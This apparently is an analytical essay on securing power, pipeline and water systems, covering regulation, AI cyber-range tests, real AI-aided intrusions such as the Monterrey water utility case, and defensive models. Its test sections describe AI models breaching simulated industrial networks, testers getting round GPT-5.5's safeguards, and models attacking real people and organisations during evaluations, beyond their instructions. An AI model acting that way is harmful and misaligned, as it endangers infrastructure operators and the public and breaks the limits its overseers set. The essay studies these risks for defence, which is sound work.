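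Supporters of regulation argue that voluntary schemes work only for owners who would have acted anyway. The nuclear industry had a voluntary programme from 2005 and pipelines had guidelines for years, but regulators decided that neither was enough. Assante's 2009 survey shows the problem with letting owners decide whether a rule applies to them. A binding rule also helps engineers argue for a budget, and a regulated utility can usually recover the cost of required work through its prices. This fits the survey finding that regulated organisations spend more on monitoring, but the evidence that they lose less in an attack comes from only a handful of cases.

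Critics say the money goes into paperwork. FERC estimated that CIP-003-11 would take 1,673 companies 257,642 hours and cost them about $25 million, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Bolsters Cyber Defenses for Low-Impact Power Grids*. That is 154 hours and $15,000 per company, apparently spread over three years. TSA's estimate for pipelines is 80,231 hours a year, which comes to about 800 hours per company, or 40 per cent of one full-time job.

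These are the agencies' own estimates and may be low, but a large pipeline company could spare the time even if the true figures were twice as high. At a waterworks with two operators, fifty hours a year would be more than a week's work for one of them, and the same person also has to find the modem. Small utilities therefore need someone to do part of the work the rules require, as the EPA's regional offices did when they contacted the owners of exposed water-system screens.

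There is better evidence for the complaint that rules keep utilities on old practices. The CIP standards assumed that each system was a separate physical machine. Office data centres had long used virtualisation, which runs several simulated computers on one machine and makes it easier to restore a damaged system from a copy. NERC submitted revised standards for approval in July 2024, and FERC approved them on 19 March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). FERC expects the change to help utilities adopt virtualisation, which implies that the old wording held them back.

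Utilities will wait about two more years for the new virtualization standards and definitions to take effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the start date as 1 April 2028. But it also gives the rule for setting that date, the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, which would make it 1 July 2028.

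Performance-based rules, such as TSA's, let a company change its methods without waiting for the rules to be rewritten. They are harder to check than a fixed deadline, such as 35 days, because an auditor has to judge whether the company's own plan is good enough, and two auditors may disagree.

John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that sells automated security, told Sabin that attackers will always be faster than defenders who depend on budget cycles and multi-year legislation. That is true of any rule written in response to a particular attack, and it will become more so as AI tools shorten the attacker's work. Speed matters less for requirements that do not depend on the method of attack. For example, the separated networks that nuclear plants completed in 2012 also obstruct a script that an AI system wrote in 2026, as long as the networks have been maintained.

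## Tests of AI systems and AI-aided attacks

How long such barriers hold depends partly on how well AI systems can attack them and the equipment behind them. Most published tests cover only office networks. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, built CritBench, a test for digital substations, because earlier tests largely ignored the special protocols and constraints of plants. Stormbreaker, a US government testbed for AI in power systems and operational technology, came out only in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Few results therefore exist for control equipment. The office tests still matter because the attackers in Ukraine crossed from the office network to the control system every time.

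### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. A model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a chain of steps to reach a goal without human help. AISI's range for industrial control systems, Cooling Tower, has seven steps, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Another range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

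AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but it never completed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete it. Both models got stuck among the ordinary office computers in the Cooling Tower range, so their failure isn't evidence that they are bad at attacking plant equipment.

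By May, AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 66 per cent after three attempts and 97 per cent after ten. A failed attempt on the range uses up nothing but computing. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

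Earlier models could not get past the office computers, but many water utilities lack that barrier because their PLCs are wired to cellular modems. The Cooling Tower result is more worrying for plants that keep their controllers behind an office network, because a model has now got through one to a control system by itself, though only in a simulation that nobody was defending.

AISI also tracks how fast the models improve. It measures or estimates how long human experts take on separate hacking tasks, then works out the longest task, in expert time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

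At the February rate, task length would grow fivefold in 11 months. Owners who were warned in April 2026 would need the same amount of time to secure half of their exposed Rockwell controllers. AISI warns against reading its curve as a forecast. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the test can now barely measure those models.

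### A hardened office network

In December 2026 AISI reported on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate areas for office work, administration and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that blocks malicious programs. It has no planted attack route. AISI told the models only that they had to gain administrative control of the research area.

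*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI lists many limits of its testing. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The systems lacked the last few months of patches, and one of Windows's stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. For a utility, the most important limit is that no security staff were watching.

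*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, is less alarming about the same model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attacks and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52 per cent for evading detection, against 51 for its predecessor, although its other skills had improved sharply. OpenAI said before the release that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

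These findings are compatible, since a network can be better protected than most and still be less well protected than Irregular's hardest targets. Few plants are near either standard. Dragos found poor segmentation in 81 per cent of its assessments in 2025, and manufacturers took five months or more to fix flaws in operator-screen software, much longer than a 15-hour run.

### Moving equipment in a laboratory

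The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models had no prior knowledge of the systems, but adapted when blocked and met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, a model went from a compromised perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives the impression that this time included manipulating the equipment, but Townsend's narrower account is probably the safer reading.

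Most plants' monitoring would be too slow to detect an attack that took 16 minutes before it was over. In the 2025 SANS survey, only 49 per cent of the reported break-ins were detected within 24 hours, the survey's fastest category. The Ukrainian staff who stopped the attack of April 2022 had weeks to notice the intruders.

Booz Allen also sells security services, and a laboratory built for a demonstration is likely to be simpler than a plant that several contractors have altered over thirty years. In the test, the models did complete the last step, making a machine move, as one would expect with controllers that obey any command.

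### Plans on paper

The security company Frenos published the largest of these tests in October 2026. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a particular goal. Of the nearly 17,000 test runs, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*).

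| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | about 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's supervision. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had 252, and chance would explain differences of only about six percentage points either way. The gaps are therefore mostly real, but their causes are unclear. Surprisingly, an open-weight model did better than three models that the researchers placed at the frontier. Those three may have refused some requests, as their makers intend, or performed poorly with the simple set-up. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check these explanations.

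Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the models would have done better with a more capable set-up, which would mean the scores understate their ability. However, the scores overstate the danger to a plant, because Frenos scored only plans. A good plan can fail at its first step if the owner has changed a password or the controller runs different firmware. Some of the models that wrote good plans might also have been able to carry them out, but the test did not measure this.

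### One controller, with help

Forescout's test shows how far a plan can be from a working attack. Its researchers already had an exploit for one model of PLC made by the German company WAGO. The exploit used a flaw, publicly catalogued in 2021, that let an attacker run code on the controller without a password. The researchers asked Claude to adapt the exploit to a similar WAGO model, and gave it the original code, a copy of the second model's firmware and a real controller for testing.

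Forescout reports that Claude soon crashed the controller. Taking control was much harder. Claude followed false leads, and a researcher had to steer it and help it read the firmware. The researchers also switched to a stronger version, Claude Opus 4.6. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in usage fees. Once the main obstacle was gone, Claude produced two working programs for the controller in 12 minutes.

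The researchers then asked Claude for a way to keep control of the device. One of its attempts overwrote the wrong part of the memory and destroyed the controller.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the first part faster and more cheaply without AI, and without damaging the controller. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported the work on 1 September, when Opus 4.6 was no longer among the strongest models. In April, that model had completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's company network test, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. Forescout's test therefore probably understates what a researcher could do with the models of late 2026.

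An attacker pays to develop an exploit once per controller model and can then use it on every device with the same firmware. Scans found about 1,200 exposed MicroLogix 1400 controllers with an old flaw. If an exploit for them cost as much in fees as Forescout's, that would be 45 cents per controller. The main cost is the specialist who has to work with the AI. If later AI models need less of that help, owners can no longer assume that attackers will ignore flaws in obscure equipment. Forescout advises owners to stop treating "hard to exploit" as a good reason to put off a patch.

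A destroyed controller was a failure for the researchers, but it would suit an attacker who only wants to stop a pump.

### Siemens controllers and a Mexican water utility

The best official evidence that attackers are using AI against controllers is an August 2026 advisory (AA26-231A) from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers. The agencies judge that the attackers are testing the scripts against particular controller models and reading data from plants to learn how to disrupt them later. The scripts have also written data to controllers, possibly as a trial. The main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The advisory does not report that any plant stopped as a result.

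The weaknesses are old, but the agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to exploit them. They give no measurement. An experienced engineer could have written similar scripts without AI, because a free programming library already handled much of the work. AI gives the most help to people who could not have written them at all.

Dragos has published a more detailed case, in which an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files, and Dragos examined more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written attack scripts. The intruder used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to sort the stolen data and write summaries in Spanish.

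According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder had shown no prior interest in control systems and told Claude only to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office, identified it, unprompted, as a possible route to the control system, and rated it a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them in bulk on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control system.

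Claude recognised the server within hours of entering the office network, and Dragos says people usually take much longer. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring and exploiting the network, and improved it as attempts failed. Every technique in the program was already public. Dragos concluded that AI gave the intruder no new ability against control systems but made those systems easier to notice.

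Dragos, which sells monitoring, says the case shows why owners should not rely on prevention alone. That is sensible advice, but prevention worked here. The login page had no second factor, but Claude could not guess the password.

With AI, one person can also run more attacks at once. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

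### What a real plant adds

An intruder in a real plant can be caught, which the ranges mostly leave out. AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Suppose that a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts, as in Cooling Tower, and that staff notice a share *c* of the failures and throw it out for good. With *p* for the chance of success per attempt, its chance of ever succeeding is

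P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))

If nobody ever notices the failed attempts, the attacker's chance of eventually getting into a plant is 100 per cent. It falls to 46 per cent if staff notice half of them, and to 32 per cent if they notice nine in ten. Good monitoring could protect one plant fairly well against today's models, but an attacker who tries ten plants that notice half of the failed attempts can still expect to get into four or five of them.

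Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore networks without necessarily setting off alarms. Irregular's evasion score suggests that they avoid detection about half the time in tests. In their advice on Siemens controllers, the agencies assume that the scripts still leave traces, such as connections at odd hours or at regular, machine-like intervals. Only owners who record the traffic can see these traces, and about half of the owners in the 2025 SANS survey had detection tools made for industrial systems.

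The ranges also leave out the physical process. AISI's ranges are networks of computers with planted weaknesses, so completing Cooling Tower does not show that a real tower would overheat. Water takes time to warm up, operators can intervene, and a separate safety system may shut the plant down, as one did when the Triton attackers made a mistake. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial systems. Even a failed attempt may therefore interrupt a service, so an AI that makes mistakes is easier to notice but also more dangerous.

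### How much AI has changed

THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research from a security conference that August and, much as Dragos does, reports that attacks are becoming faster and more numerous while the methods stay the same. The Siemens advisory also fits this pattern. Steve Swick, a former security chief at American Electric Power, told Sabin that the clock is moving faster than ever. Thomas mentioned that an AI can be patient when mapping a network because it never has to eat or sleep.

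There is good evidence that AI saves attackers time on office networks, but the evidence for controllers is weak, and Forescout's human expert might have been quicker without AI. Where equipment stays open to the internet for months, the danger comes more from new attackers without much skill than from faster ones. Attackers' speed matters more for equipment behind a firewall.

How soon unskilled attackers get strong models depends partly on safeguards. The Decoder reports that AISI's testers took six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking requests, and AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's later fixes worked. Attackers can run open-weight models without such protections. AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on its hacking tests, a smaller gap than in 2025, but it does not know whether they will match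 the closed models' latest jumps in performance.

An infrastructure owner who learns what a closed model can do therefore has perhaps four to seven months before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. At the half-lives the scans suggest, much of the equipment would still be exposed by then.

| Exposed devices | Half-life | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
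| Water HMIs, owners contacted | 30 days | 6% | 1% |
| Rockwell controllers, after a public warning | 11 months | 78% | 64% |
| Rockwell controllers, long-run pace | 6.9 years | 97% | 94% |

### Protection by obscurity

Many plants have long had some unplanned protection against attack. Outsiders could not easily find the equipment, few of them understood it, and every site was different, so an intruder often didn't know what to do next. Sivesind calls this a thin layer of "security by obscurity" and, following Dragos, says it is gone.

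Search engines for connected devices had already made exposed equipment easy to find. AI mostly weakens the protection that came from attackers not understanding how that equipment works. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, one specialist worries that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, letting anyone determined enough learn how a control loop works. Another says that larger criminal groups are already building their own AI models for attacks from open-source ones.

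Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. In the handful that reached machinery, the outcome depended on whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). One attacker with that knowledge got into the refrigeration controls of an Israeli food producer and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Kaspersky also warns that knowledge of industrial processes is building up in public AI models.

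Sivesind's verdict is still too broad. A manual explains how a controller stores numbers, but not which number is the upper set point of a particular town's tank. An intruder has to get that from the plant, by copying the project file or watching the readings, as the Iranian-affiliated group did in the spring of 2026. AI can probably make sense of a stolen project file much faster than a newcomer could, but it still needs the file, and staff have a chance to notice the theft.

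Obscurity also differs from the other protections in that its owner does nothing to maintain it and cannot tell when it is gone, because no scan or audit would detect the loss. A small waterworks that was safe mainly because few people understood its old controllers becomes less safe with each new AI model, even if nothing at the pumping station changes. The owner has to replace obscurity with a real protection, such as a password or a firewall.

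### AI acting on its own account

There is little evidence of AI systems attacking infrastructure in pursuit of goals that no person gave them. No such attack on a power, pipeline or water operator is known. Dragos says its investigations have not even found human attackers using AI that can autonomously breach and disrupt a plant.

Most of the evidence comes from outside critical infrastructure. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. There is no sign that the victims included infrastructure operators. OpenAI also said that the model Astra was not involved in "exploiting Hugging Face", a site where developers share AI models, which suggests that another model was. These cases make it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model would go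 beyond its instructions, but they reveal little about whether one would choose to attack a power station or could do it much harm.

The Monterrey case is partly relevant. Claude identified the control-system server without being asked to look for one, but it was exploring the network on a human intruder's orders and would have stopped if the intruder had.

Forescout considers the more immediate risk to be an ordinary accident, in which an AI agent with permission to work on a plant takes a wrong action. This happened in its own test, where Claude destroyed the controller while following instructions. A utility that lets an AI agent reprogram its forty pumping stations could lose pumps the same way, without any attacker. Testing each change on a spare controller first would limit the loss to that device, provided the agent cannot reach the controllers in the stations.

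## Could AI let defenders work faster? Models and arguments

AI tools can speed up defenders as well as attackers, but they mainly shorten the time spent on reading, writing and analysis. Hardening also involves waiting for an outage, driving to a pumping station and finding the money for a new controller. How much AI could speed up owners' work therefore depends on what delays each kind of hardening.

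### What holds up the work

| Hardening | Main obstacle | What AI could shorten | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking devices off the internet | knowledge of which devices exist | searching bills, contracts and scan records | visiting the site, paying for a safer connection |
| Passwords and multi-factor login | labour | listing accounts, writing instructions | changing each device, telling every shift |
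| Patching | planned outages | writing, sorting and testing patches | waiting for the outage |
| Segmentation | knowledge of which machines must communicate, then labour | analysing traffic, drafting firewall rules | installing the firewall, checking that nothing stops |
| Replacing controllers | money and equipment supply | converting the old program, writing tests | buying, delivering and installing |
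| Manual operation | labour | writing procedures and exercises | crews and practice |

AI would probably help defenders most where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. A utility with forty pumping stations could give a model ten years of phone bills and contractors' invoices and have a list of possible modems the same day. A clerk could do the same work, but small utilities rarely have one to spare.

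A lack of legal authority can delay any of the six. For example, an agency may need a legal power to learn from a phone company who owns an exposed controller. AI cannot grant that power or approve the budget in place of the town council.

### The limit on the overall speed-up

If AI can shorten a share *p* of the elapsed time, and does so by a factor *s*, the whole job gets faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

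Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI makes the tasks that take up half of a job's time ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if those tasks took no time, the job would go only twice as fast.

The table applies the formula with *s* = 10. The patching times come from the manufacturers' records and outage cycles described earlier, and the other two rows are illustrations.

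| Job | Time AI can shorten | Time it cannot | p | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and unplugging a forgotten modem | 60 days | 6 days | 0.91 | 5.5 |
| Patching, an outage every 6 months | 167 days | 91 days | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| Patching, an outage every 12 months | 167 days | 182 days | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| Replacing a controller | 40 days | 360 days | 0.10 | 1.1 |

The patching rows are generous, since they assume that AI can shorten everything a manufacturer does between receiving a report and releasing a patch.

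These gains are small compared with what an attacker might get. In the earlier example of an exploit written in one week, owners had to cut their half-life from 52 weeks to two to keep pace. A speed-up of 1.8 would cut it only to 29 weeks, and 976 of 1,000 controllers would still be open when the exploit was ready.

### Patching a controller while it runs

A plant that could patch a running controller would not have to wait for an outage. *ICSPatch* (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2022) presents a tool that does this for PLCs that use Codesys, a commercial software platform used in products from at least 80 manufacturers. The tool repairs the plant's own control program, such as one that starts a pump when the level falls below 3 metres. A flaw in such a program can let a crafted input overwrite the wrong memory and crash the controller.

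An engineer copies the program to a spare PLC and finds an input that crashes it. ICSPatch reruns the program in a simulation and traces which instruction let the bad value through. It then writes a patch of 56 or 64 bytes, usually a check that a number is not too large, and loads it into unused memory on the working PLC. Finally, it changes one instruction so that the program runs the patch from then on. It makes this change, which takes less than half a microsecond, while the control program is idle.

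ICSPatch located the flaw in all 44 test programs. For the 24 that the researchers wrote, loading the patch took at most a third of a second and slowed the program by no more than 17 microseconds per cycle, while a typical cycle lasts milliseconds or longer. The researchers also connected a real PLC to a simulation of a desalination plant. A crafted input crashed the unpatched controller and sharply reduced the output of fresh water, but with the patch, production continued as normal.

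The tool is far from solving the problem in real plants. It recognises only certain kinds of flaw and fixes only the first one it finds. An engineer has to choose the limit for the check and test the result on the spare PLC. Siemens and Rockwell controllers, the main targets of 2026, do not use Codesys. The researchers also assume that the attacker cannot change the control program, but attackers did this to exposed controllers in 2026. Other research tools can patch the firmware of some devices while the devices are running, but one of them works only on a particular family of chips.

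Even so, this research matters because patching would go 1.5 to 2.1 times faster without the wait for an outage. If AI also made the remaining steps ten times faster, the total would fall from 258 to 349 days to about 17 days, which is 15 to 21 times faster. That is less than the 24 days that attack code typically took to become public in 2025.

### Who gains from finding more flaws

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how it changes when both sides invest more. In their model of software flaws, extra investment favours attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe also found wide variation across military scenarios, with missiles probably favouring the attacker.

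A simplified version shows why the advantage can shift from attacker to defender. Suppose both search the same product with equal skill, and each independently finds any given flaw with probability *x*. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which make up a share x(1 − x) of the total. As *x* increases, that share first rises and then falls, because a defender who finds nearly every flaw leaves the attacker almost none to use.

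Plant owners may not fix every flaw that defenders find. If they fix only a share *f*, the attacker can use x(1 − fx). Dodson and colleagues' scans suggest that owners updated or replaced at most about 7 per cent of exposed Rockwell controllers in four years, so the last column uses *f* = 0.07.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable by the attacker if owners close every flaw found | Usable if owners close 7% |
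|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 48% |
| 90% | 9% | 84% |
| 99% | 1% | 92% |

Under these formulas, if both sides get better at searching, the defender eventually benefits only if owners close more than half of what defenders find. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) cites a similar point by Shevlane and Dafoe, that a defensive solution has less effect where it is hard or costly to spread.

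### Lohn and Jackson's models

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, by Lohn and Jackson (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a more detailed model of the search for flaws and the race to patch them.

One model of the search for software flaws gives the number of new flaws found per week, R, as R = C·t^(−α), where t is the time in weeks. *C* is roughly the number found in the first week, and α measures how quickly the search gets harder. A simple automated tool that feeds random inputs to a program has an α of 2 to 4 and finds almost nothing more after a few months. People who hunt flaws for rewards have an α of about 0.4 as a group. If they started at 6 flaws a week, they would find about 1.2 a week after a year and one every two weeks after ten years. A more inventive AI with an α of 0.04 that started at the same rate would still find almost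 five a week after ten years.

Lohn and Jackson conclude that inventive search tools could do harm by finding a steady flow of new flaws, whereas fast but unimaginative tools are better for cleaning up a product before its release. Their reasoning applies strongly to controllers, which stay in service for decades. They acknowledge that the flaws in any product must eventually run out, but human searchers show no sign of reaching that point.

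Their model of the patching race multiplies the share of systems still unpatched after *t* days by the share of flaws for which someone has written an exploit. It covers the 22 per cent of flaws that become public before a patch exists. Half of the systems adopt a patch within about 100 days of its release, and the share of flaws with an exploit grows as 0.135·t^0.349·e^(−0.00079t). With these numbers, the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41 per cent after 55 days and falls to 8.5 per cent after a year.

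They then changed one step at a time. Writing patches instantly made little difference to exposure, because most of the delay comes after a patch is written. Writing exploits instantly greatly increased exposure. Installing patches five times faster greatly reduced it, even when exploits were instant, and helped more than any improvement in writing patches.

The 100-day figure comes from a study of software in general. For exposed industrial devices, Wang and colleagues give figures of 60 days and more than 117 days, but Dodson and colleagues' records of individual PLCs imply a half-life of 20 years or more. With a 20-year half-life, the same model leaves about 77 per cent of controllers open after a year instead of 8.5 per cent. Patching five times faster would lower that only to 67 per cent.

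Both figures are probably too high for plants today, because the model assumes that people eventually write exploits for most flaws. EmberOT found that attackers had used only 1.3 per cent of serious industrial flaws. The model therefore describes what plants would face if AI made exploits for controllers as common as exploits for office software.

Lohn and Jackson were less worried about phishing, the deceptive e-mails that started the 2015 attack in Ukraine. In their baseline, an attacker has a 28 per cent chance of getting in unnoticed by sending 26 messages, the number that gives him the best odds. If an AI writes the messages as well as a skilled human deceiver, the chance rises to 84 per cent with nine messages. A filter that recognises a quarter of the AI's messages brings the chance back down to 28 per cent.

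### When both sides speed up equally

Two models from 2026 deal with the backlog of unfixed flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that AI shifts the bottleneck from finding flaws to repairing them. For example, if a plant's staff can handle ten relevant flaws a month and AI doubles the number arriving from eight to sixteen, the backlog grows by six a month and reaches 72 after a year. The paper recommends first fixing the flaws that attackers actually use, reducing what attackers can reach, and planning for a backlog that never clears.

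Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add that attackers gather around an open flaw. In their model, the expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only while the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover and patch flaws. AI can make a system exceed this limit even if it strengthens both sides in the same proportion, because the step that limits the defence can change.

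An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen at a plant. Repairs take ten months on average, half of it spent waiting for an outage, and the number of attackers using a flaw doubles every year. Owners then close about 10 per cent of the open flaws each month, while the number of attackers grows by about 6 per cent. If AI makes the attackers and every part of the repair except the wait three times faster, repairs take 6.7 months and owners close 15 per cent of the open flaws each month, but the number of attackers grows by 17 per cent.

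*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that searching for flaws helps both attackers and defenders, while rewriting code to remove them helps only defenders. Unplugging a modem or installing a firewall also helps only defenders, so public money for AI tools would do more good supporting such work than funding another search for flaws.

### Project Glasswing so far

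Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, is the largest test of AI-aided flaw-finding for defence. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older model had helped it find two versions earlier.

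Repairs went much more slowly where volunteers maintain the software. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, and the maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said most reports were less than 90 days old and more patches would follow.

That explanation has since weakened. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the start. Anthropic had reported fewer than a tenth of its 26,153 findings to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Depending on which number is right, maintainers had fixed roughly 9 to 18 per cent of the reported findings that still stood.

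Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent that rating. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but the figures come from Anthropic's ledger. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) had raised similar doubts earlier in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

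Companies that repaired their own code did better. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Water and power companies can seldom do this, because the code in their controllers belongs to the manufacturer. Rajput and colleagues found many open-source parts in controllers' firmware, so a Glasswing repair may have to pass from a volunteer to the manufacturer and then wait for the utility's next outage before it reaches a pumping station.

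Industrial operators also felt left out at first. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that those who chose the first participants had not been thinking about industrial systems.

### Programmes for utilities

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced on 8 October 2026, is meant to fill that gap. It gives AI models, on-site engineers and threat research to eleven companies that already serve infrastructure owners, including Dragos, Rockwell Automation and Hitachi. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, quotes the company's caveat that infrastructure "is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

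Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that it is unclear who will pay for the computing and how the partners will test repairs without disrupting utilities. Rockwell's participation may matter most, since a manufacturer can shorten the work done before a patch reaches the plant.

Other programmes offer tools, training or money:

- A June 2026 executive order set up a central channel between infrastructure operators, the federal government and AI companies, according to S&P Global.
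- Anthropic committed up to $15 million in Claude credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, of which smaller ones can get up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. That would cover 150 such grants, in a country with about 50,000 water systems that serve residents all year.
- Project Watershed 250, a federal pilot that began in Texas on 31 August, connects water utilities with security companies for six months (Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026)).
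- OpenAI's Daybreak for America gives water and electricity suppliers access to its models. OpenAI is also building the models into the products of more than 35 technology and security firms (Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026)).
- Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute launched a foundation to strengthen the cyber defences of American utilities, one of several efforts that Sabin says should lower costs.

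None of these has published results on how many weaknesses utilities have closed. Most offer models or advice, which help utilities that lack knowledge, but an operator with forty stations may have a greater need for another worker.

The clearest measured gain for defenders of a water plant comes from a laboratory. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude re-enact attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant to see which ones the defences missed. The laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The work was done in summer 2025 with a model that is now well behind the best. A plant could repeat such a test after every change to its firewall, which few can afford to do with human testers. Someone still has to fix the weaknesses the test finds.

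### Reasons for optimism

In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), the security consultant Patrick Miller makes the best case for disconnecting equipment first. He starts from a CISA alert of 30 November about software that lets AI models run an attack step by step. CISA found that these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the tactics or the vulnerabilities. Even an AI that works a hundred times faster than a person cannot reach a disconnected controller. Miller argues that plants cannot patch as fast as attackers work, but they can control how much of their equipment is online. He says they should put whatever must stay connected behind one closely managed entry point.

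The advice is sound, but owners cannot disconnect modems they do not know about, and a single entry point is only as secure as its login. Miller cites a Microsoft report on a China-aligned group that used such a tool to try logins at more than 2,250 organisations, at 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases the group gained privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours.

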